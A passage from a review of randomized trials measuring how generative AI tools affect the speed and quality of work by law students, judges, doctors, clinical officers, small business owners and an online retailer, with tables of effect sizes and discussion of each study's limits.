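| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% (16% to 48%) | +0.24 (+0.07 to +0.41) |
| Handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% (10% to 32%) | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.21) |
| Memo | 244 | 216 | 12% (2% to 22%) | −0.07 (−0.34 to +0.18) |

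GPT-4 saved time on all four assignments, but it clearly improved grades only on the contract, by about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. The average time saving across the four assignments was 22%, but total working time fell by 19%, because the memo took almost half of that time and had the smallest percentage saving.

The differences between assignments are less certain than the table suggests. The confidence intervals overlap, and the same group used GPT-4 on both assignments where it seemed to help most. If that group had slightly faster and better students, GPT-4 would look more useful on the complaint and the contract than it was, and less useful on the other two. The groups had similar first-semester grades, so a large difference in ability is unlikely. However, 22 people dropped out and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list, which could have made the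 groups less similar.

On the complaint and the contract, GPT-4 raised weaker students' grades the most. A student who scored one point lower than another on a different assignment tended to score 0.66 points lower on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points lower with it. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier study of law school exams, also found that GPT-4's effect depended heavily on a student's starting skill. GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

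Before they knew their grades, the students in the 2023 trial also ranked the four assignments by how much GPT-4 had helped, and their ranking matched the measured effects on grades. By contrast, the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI saved them time at all. Ranking tasks may be easier than estimating the size of a gain.

### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024 that differ from GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model. Vincent AI, made by the legal technology company vLex, searches legal sources, gives what it finds to a language model, and supplies ready-made instructions for common legal tasks.

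The researchers recruited 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the researchers randomized which tool went with which assignment (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). This avoids the main weakness of the 2023 design, in which one group had AI for both of the first two assignments. The assignments included an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

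LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the range of effects across assignments in the first version of the paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six assignments | +8% to +15% | +10% to +28% |
| Time, on five of the six assignments | −14% to −37% | −12% to −28% |
| Productivity | +38% to +115% | +34% to +140% |

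In the journal version, the statistically significant productivity gains range from 50% to 130%, on five of the six assignments. These figures are larger than the changes in time and quality would suggest. If productivity means quality divided by time, then even the largest changes with o1-preview, 28% better work in 28% less time, would raise it by only 78% (1.28/0.72). The researchers may have averaged the students' individual ratios, which gives extra weight to people who finish very quickly, as the earnings per minute in Merali's trial did. The separate figures for time and quality are a better guide to what an employer would gain.

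The quality gains were in work related to lawsuits. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only business document in the trial. In the 2023 trial, by contrast, a contract was the only assignment on which GPT-4 clearly raised grades. Neither trial is enough to conclude that AI helps with contracts in general, because each result comes from a single assignment, and the contracts and tools differed.

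Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three assignments, which had not happened with GPT-4. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students' work more accurate when they had to analyze a complaint they had been given.

### Invented cases

A language model can produce a realistic citation to a court case that does not exist, because legal citations follow a standard form (the names of two parties, a volume, a page and a year) and the model was trained on many of them. A lawyer who copies a fake citation into a brief misleads the court.

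Retrieval is meant to prevent this. The tool searches a database of real cases and statutes for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers from these passages and cites them, so it doesn't have to reconstruct cases from its training, and the lawyer can check the answer against the cited passages.

In the trial, the researchers found 11 pieces of invented material in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), published by Vincent's maker, vLex, reports 4 in work done without AI and advertises that Vincent invented less than people did. A difference of one error can't support that claim. All three rates were low, since there were about 250 assignments under each condition. The difference between the two tools is also uncertain. If they were equally prone to invention and the errors were independent,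 a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. The result is consistent with retrieval reducing invention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools also used different models and Vincent supplied its own instructions.

Even with retrieval, the search can also miss the most important case, and the model can misread a real one. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes an informal test in which experienced public defenders (lawyers for people who cannot afford one) put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a chosen set of documents. The tool had a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of its answers had problems, such as missing the nuances of the legal context. Specialized products make mistakes too. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals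 court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's legal research assistant.

The students in both trials did not risk losing a client's case or being punished by a judge for citing a case that does not exist. Practising lawyers do, so they have more reason to check every citation, which would use up some of the time saved. Experienced lawyers may also gain less than students, since GPT-4 did little to raise the better students' grades. In "Can AI Make Lawyers Better?", an episode of the podcast *AI and the Future of Law*, Schwarcz describes a later trial in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI.

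Choi and colleagues nevertheless consider the time savings they measured a lower bound, because lawyers will have better models, specialized tools and more practice. They are probably right about the tools, but students doing a simulated assignment for a flat fee may have checked their work less than a lawyer would, which would make the savings look larger.

### Checking debt cases for a court

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task with a definite right answer. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued, but it is still supposed to check the company's paperwork first. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188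 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused in 4% because of serious defects and awarded less money in another 10%.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build an assistant using GPT-4.1. It finds the relevant pages for each requirement, extracts quotations and confirms that they appear in the files before making a recommendation. They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 real cases each, with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training.

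Students with the assistant reviewed each requirement 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. They were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% without the assistant. The time saving was largest, at 34%, for checking the date of the last payment, which meant searching through pages of evidence for one fact. It was 18% for tracing who had owned the debt, which required more reasoning, and 7% for confirming that the defendant had agreed to the debt, where students knew which document to look at. The 18% and 7% savings could be due to chance.

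These results fit an earlier trial with 206 law students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues report that AI that highlighted passages in a complaint cut the time for a task by 30%. Worledge and colleagues report that AI summaries of complaints neither saved time nor improved the work. A highlight leads the reader to the evidence, whereas a careful reader may still have to check a summary against the original.

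Much of the gain in accuracy in the Los Angeles study came from fewer false alarms. Of the 11 reviews where the case had a defect that should have prevented judgment, students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it. The assistant helped more when a company had asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of 18 such errors with it and 11 without it. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation, but they corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the differences could be due to chance. In Merali's trial, by contrast, people made the strongest models' work worse. It may have helped the Los Angeles students that they could check each answer against a quotation.

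The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which court staff do not have. They also rejected far more cases than the court does. Because staff have four minutes per case, the assistant might help them catch more defects than it helped the students catch, or they might simply accept its recommendations.

### Judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment took place in working courts. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a three-week course on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT was an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

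Judges trained on JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times and sent it 212 requests on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 requests for judges who had the tool but took only the general course. Training also shifted judges' use of the tool toward improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is more likely and harder to detect. Even brief training can increase use. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a trial with 164 law students in which ten minutes of training raised the share who used AI on an exam from 26% to 41%. But more use is not always better. The BCG consultants who received training did worst on the brand exercise.

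Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases only by district. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared changes in this number across districts with different shares of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in early 2024. In a district with the median share, 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per resolved case did not rise, and judges did not report longer hours.

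This estimate is weaker evidence than the random assignment of judges suggests. A district's share of trained judges also depends on how many of its judges volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues found that such districts looked similar to the others before the training, which makes that possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

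The effect is also surprisingly large. If training 20% of judges raises total output by 6.3%, each trained judge would have to resolve about 32% more cases, assuming the other judges' output did not change. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so each trained judge would resolve roughly 440 extra cases a year, or two for every request sent to JudgeGPT. A judge might reuse one good draft in several cases, and the course itself may have improved how judges worked. But such limited use of a chatbot seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

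The evidence that quality did not fall is also incomplete. Appeals within the district courts are an early sign of mistakes, but reversals by higher courts can take years. An AI grader somewhat preferred the later opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, but this comparison covered only 259 judges and the difference could be due to chance.

### What practising lawyers report

Evidence on lawyers in firms and legal aid offices relies more on self-reports. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study by Chien and Kim (2024), who gave legal aid professionals a month of access to AI tools. Ninety percent of respondents said they had become more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools. METR's first trial gives reason to distrust such self-reports. But legal aid offices usually have more clients than they can help, so even a modest real gain would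 matter there.

Lawyers were less enthusiastic in a more recent survey, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). Most of the more than 700 respondents used AI at work, but they reported modest gains in efficiency.

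## Doctors and clinics

Doctors diagnose patients, choose treatments and write notes. Trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions mainly measure quality, while trials of note-writing mainly measure speed. Two large studies at a chain of clinics in Nairobi measured both, and also checked whether patients got better. The tools in all these studies use language models. Programs that read X-rays and other scans are a different technology, so their results don't show what a language model adds.

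### Diagnosis with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. About half the doctors were fully qualified, and the rest were still training in their specialty. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

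For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Doctors with GPT-4 were also 82 seconds faster on cases that took about nine minutes. Both differences could be due to chance.

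The researchers also had GPT-4 do the cases alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (2 to 30). It also scored higher than the doctors who could use it.

Low take-up can't explain this, because all 22 doctors in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used it. Either the doctors did not get the model's best answer, or they did not act on it. Their prompts may have been worse, since the researchers had refined their own over several rounds and gave the model the whole case, whereas a doctor might ask one narrow question. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot once or never. Doctors who had already formed an opinion may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.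 Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained more, about 5 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 16.

The scoring may also have favored the model. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, the same as a complete account of the findings supporting one of the three candidate diagnoses, and a blank earned nothing. GPT-4 can fill in every box within seconds, but a doctor with an hour for six cases has to leave things out. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect thoroughness rather than better diagnosis. The model also started from a clinician's summary of the relevant facts, and finding those facts is much of the work with a real patient. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue for letting the model diagnose alone.

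Merali found the same pattern among consultants and analysts who used the strongest models. The law students in Los Angeles performed no worse than their AI assistant, but it gave them quotations to check, whereas the doctors in the diagnosis trial had only a chat window.

### Treatment decisions

The same group ran a second trial on how doctors decide what to do for a patient once they understand the problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, reports that 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases between November 2023 and April 2024. The questions had no single right answer, so a panel of experts agreed on a marking scheme. Doctors again had either GPT-4 and their usual sources or the usual sources alone.

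Doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about 119 seconds longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review.

The two results may not contradict each other. Their confidence intervals overlap, and a true gain of 5 points on both kinds of task would fit the data from both trials. If the difference is real, it could come from the tasks, the marking schemes or how doctors used the chatbot. Some of the gain may also come from the extra two minutes, since a longer answer has more chances to match the marking scheme.

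If poor prompting is the problem, it may help to write the prompt in advance. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial motivated by the first result, gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor. A tool can also give advice without being asked, as one did in the care of real patients in Kenya.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, Penda gave some of its officers AI Consult, a program built into the electronic patient record that looks for mistakes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

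Whenever an officer moved on from an important field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the program sent the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returned a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green meant no concerns and appeared as a check mark. Yellow appeared as a bell that the officer could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the officer had to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer could still leave the decision unchanged. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

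Penda did a lot of testing to work out when the tool should interrupt officers. It first tried running the check only when a patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, because these alerts came very often and officers who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

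Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits from late January to mid-April. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, then graded the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The errors they found fell by the following percentages:

| Type of error | First month (95% interval) | March and April (95% interval) |
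|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The second column gives the study's main result. During the first month, slow software delayed many alerts, and officers often left red ones unresolved. The program also ran invisibly for the control group, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have received. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then coached officers, had respected colleagues explain the tool, and told each officer how they ranked. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had also fixed the delays by then, so coaching may explain only part of the drop.

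The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits and a treatment error in one of every 14. These rates and the percentages in the table imply that the graders found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%, so errors were still common with it.

Officers with the tool provided better quality but took longer, spending a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit compared with 13.0 minutes for the others. At that pace, an officer with a full waiting room would see about a fifth fewer patients per hour. Most of the extra time came in visits where the tool ran many checks, so officers probably spent it responding to the advice.

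One weakness is that the graders saw only the written record. They couldn't tell whether an officer had never asked a question or had asked it without writing it down, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. The longer notes may explain why errors in the patient history fell most. They are a less convincing explanation for why graders also found fewer wrong drugs prescribed. Two doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, which makes the estimates noisier but shouldn't favor either group.

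OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the graders, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several of its employees are co-authors. Random assignment and blind grading make it hard for a sponsor to change the numbers, but OpenAI still helped decide what to measure and emphasize.

The study found no clear benefit for patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these calls. Patients' satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. They were less likely to seek help elsewhere when the officer had given them an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than when all their drugs were appropriate (12.3%).

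### The follow-up trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports another test of AI Consult, run from April to July 2025 with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The tool still used GPT-4o. This time the main outcome was patients' health, measured by treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription and death. Assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported problem.

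Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, so differences between clinics distort the raw comparison. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at another 90 of 675 did.

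The result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect when most primary care patients get better anyway. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

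Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart problem. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. If she had, the infant might well have seemed no worse two weeks later, so a 14-day outcome could have missed the error. One story can't show how often this happens.

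The quality of the records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as antibiotics for patients with a fever and treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Part of the gain may therefore have come from better documentation.

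The tool added much less time to consultations than in the earlier study. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although the mean was slightly longer with the tool. Officers may have become quicker at dealing with alerts, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. This is relevant to the puzzle in the diagnosis trial because the officers' prompting skills can't explain why they didn't follow good advice. Penda's team had written the prompt in advance. Officers may have disagreed with the advice, been in a hurry, or lacked a drug or test that it called for.

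The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. This small apparent saving doesn't account for the cost of building and maintaining the software. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda.

### Notes from recorded visits

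AI scribes are meant to save doctors time by recording and transcribing their conversations with patients, then drafting a note for the doctor to edit. *NEJM AI* published two randomized trials of AI scribes in 2025.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two products, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to neither. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, the doctors with a scribe changed as follows:

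| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Speed: time per note (95% interval) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Well-being: burnout and stress score, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) | +2.8 (+1.3 to +4.4) |
| Well-being: task load, 0 to 400, lower is better | −32 (−64 to +0.4) | −40 (−72 to −8) |

The time saving was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group became 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

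This is the effect of having access to Nabla, which doctors used in fewer than a third of visits. If Nabla saved time only on the notes it drafted, dividing the effect by that share gives a saving of about 32% per note. The estimate is rough because the interval for the effect of access is wide and doctors probably chose the visits that suited the tool.

The evidence that Nabla works better than DAX is weak. The difference between them is about 8 percentage points, but with groups of this size its margin of error is almost as large. The products also performed about equally on everything the doctors reported, and doctors with DAX felt just as much relief as those with Nabla, although they saved almost no time. Writing from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, as one programmer in METR's first trial found with AI code. The doctors also knew that they had a new tool,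 which may have influenced their answers.

Doctors in both groups reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often missing information and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event. A scribe therefore can't save all of the writing time, because someone has to check the draft while they still remember the visit clearly.

### A larger saving in Wisconsin

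The second trial tested a product called Abridge with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at UW Health, a hospital system based in Wisconsin. Everyone eventually got the tool, but whether they got it in week 1, 7 or 13 was random, as Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a talk about the results.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours, or about 21 minutes, per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours). Removing the most extreme days barely changed this estimate. Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but without the top 3% of observations the estimated reduction shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant.

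Higher take-up probably explains part of the difference from UCLA. The typical participant in Wisconsin used the tool for 71% of notes, more than twice the share at UCLA. The Wisconsin trial also accepted only people who were willing to use the technology and saw at least 20 patients a week.

The main outcome was well-being. A combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, which Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes as a 20% reduction in burnout. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, too little to be a meaningful improvement. Professional coders rated how well the billing diagnoses matched the notes, giving AI-drafted notes 6.9 out of 10 and other notes 5.9. Practitioners decided which notes to draft with the tool, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

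None of the three companies that make these products paid for the trials. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a much smaller randomized pilot of DAX, found shorter notes but no statistically significant changes.

### From minutes saved to patients seen

A 2026 study in *JAMA* compared clinicians who had adopted AI scribes with those who had not, among about 8,600 clinicians at several American health systems. About 20% were adopters. According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review published the same year, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7) and saw 0.49 more patients a week (0.17 to 0.81).

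The 13.4 minutes saved is only about 3% or 4% of the time clinicians spent in patients' records before they had scribes, which was between 45 minutes and an hour for each hour of patient care, according to NEJM Clinician. Half an extra visit a week is also a small gain, though it might help pay for the software. Appointment schedules limit that gain, because finishing each note half a minute early does not free up a slot. Doctors may also prefer to go home on time, and a tool that reduces burnout could be worth buying for that reason alone.

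TechTarget reports that clinicians who used an AI scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours and saw one more patient a week. But these clinicians chose to use it that often, so they may be the ones whose work it suits best. The same doubt applies to the whole study because nobody assigned the scribes at random.

The average time saving across studies is uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates a reduction in time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. The review of emergency departments cites another pooled estimate of 0.72, with a much narrower interval. The two estimates probably differ because they pool different studies, few of them randomized.

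The benefit also depends on how the doctor wrote notes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) summarizes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Notes for children were also worse with the AI. A hospital that replaces human scribes may therefore give its doctors more work and still save money. At UW Health, the number of practitioners with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 as the AI tool spread, and Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million.

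## Business owners, online retail and advertising

Researchers have measured sales, profits or clicks in experiments with small business owners, an online retailer and makers of advertisements. Compared with time or grades, which other trials measure, these outcomes come closer to showing whether the work earns anyone more money.

### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026) reports a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited them through Facebook in 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

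Half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask questions of a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with little money. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The other half received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that such guides almost never change how a business performs, so they served as a placebo.

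The study lasted more than five months, but the owners got the assistant only after the third of seven surveys about their revenue and profit. The results therefore cover about two and a half months of use. Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index because each figure varies a lot on its own.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. In the 2024 working paper, the estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

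### A loss and a gain that cancel out

Before anyone had the assistant, Otis and colleagues ranked the owners by their results in the first three surveys and split them at the median. In the final version of the study, owners in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The earlier working paper reported an 8% loss for the weaker half, a figure people still cite.

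The two effects had opposite signs, so they partly cancelled out in the average. In the working paper, the assistant lowered the index by 0.09 standard deviations in the weaker half and raised it by 0.19 in the stronger half. The halves were the same size, so the average is (−0.09 + 0.19)/2 = 0.05. An aid agency that looked only at this figure might conclude that the assistant was harmless and cheap enough to give to everyone. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that it costs only a few dollars per person.

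Otis and colleagues compared the owners in each half with control owners who had started in the same half, so ordinary recovery or decline can't explain the result.

### How far to trust the split

Findings about subgroups are often false, because researchers can divide people in many ways and report whichever division shows an effect. If a tool affects no one, testing 20 unrelated divisions still gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95²⁰).

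Otis and colleagues limited this risk by registering their plan before they saw any results with the assistant. They planned to compare owners by past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT, and only past performance made a clear difference. The p-value for that difference was 0.03 after correcting for the three comparisons.

The loss is better established than the gain. With a similar correction, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss in the weaker half and 0.09 for the gain in the stronger half, which is why the final version uses the words "may have". The evidence is also weaker when the index is put on a scale similar to a logarithm, although Otis and colleagues argue that such a scale distorts values near zero.

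The results are also uncertain because the owners reported their own revenue and profit, and some in the control group probably used a chatbot anyway. The study's appendix lists 36% of participants as weekly ChatGPT users before the trial. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contradicts this by stating that 80% had never used such a tool. Two and a half months is also a short time to judge a business decision. Advertising costs money immediately and may bring in customers later, so some of the early losses could have reversed.

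### What the owners asked and what they did

The conversations don't show an obvious reason for the split. Weaker owners sent the assistant 19 messages on average and stronger owners 16, and the median owner in each half received 15 pieces of advice. Both groups asked about similar topics, such as finding customers, managing money and keeping chickens healthy. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell from the questions whether an owner belonged to the stronger or the weaker half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did about the same using the assistant's answers.

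Weaker and stronger owners made different changes afterwards. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and access to the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. It had no such effect on stronger owners, who made less common changes. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found another power source for blackouts. A car wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

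Otis and colleagues conclude that the assistant gave all owners a mix of good and bad ideas, and that stronger owners were better at choosing between them. This would explain why the result differs from those for support agents, among whom the weakest gained most. A support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but a shop owner with 15 suggestions has to decide which ones suit the shop.

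The assistant's advice could be quite general. In one of the published conversations, a milk seller had lost customers after raising prices, and the assistant recommended loyalty points, bulk discounts and smaller portions. When the seller asked what else to stock, it suggested other dairy products, but the seller later wrote that yogurt hadn't worked.

The explanation is plausible but much less certain than the split itself. Otis and colleagues looked for it after they knew the results. In a February 2024 draft, they thought weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they later dropped that idea. The figures on discounts also only partly fit the current explanation. In the control group, 55% of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weaker owners, so these measures can't be bad for every business, though they may have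 suited the stronger businesses better.

It is also unclear whether the stronger owners had better judgment, because the researchers divided owners by revenue and profit, which depend on location, luck and savings as well. An owner without the savings to buy gaming accessories or a better detergent may be able to do little except cut prices.

### Later trials of AI for businesses

Holtz thinks human coaches could help owners choose between suggestions. A trial in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, tests a similar idea. It randomly assigned self-employed people to get digital business training, a voice assistant that answers questions in Kiswahili by phone, both or neither. The intervention ended in July 2026. If training improves people's judgment, those who got both should gain more from the assistant than those who got only the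 assistant. Anderson et al. (2026) registered another trial, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, in which entrepreneurs in Kampala use a language model to understand their customers and increase demand.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 fast-growing startups, studied how firms discover where AI is useful. Startups that received information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy. The trial tested the effect of this information, not of an AI adviser, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result from Kenya.

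### Seven uses at one retailer

A large company can test AI on one narrow task at a time and measure sales directly. One of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms ran seven field experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, which Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. The platform randomly assigned customers to a version with or without AI in six of the experiments, and randomly assigned products in the one with Google advertisements.

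| Use of AI | What the control group had | Sample | Change with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | Sales +16.3% (+5% to +28%) |
| Translating and clarifying search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | Sales +2.9% (+0.1% to +5.7%) |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, or none | 4.8 million customers | Sales +2.1% (+0.4% to +3.8%) |
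| Marketing messages sent to phones | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | Sales +1.6% (−5% to +8%) |
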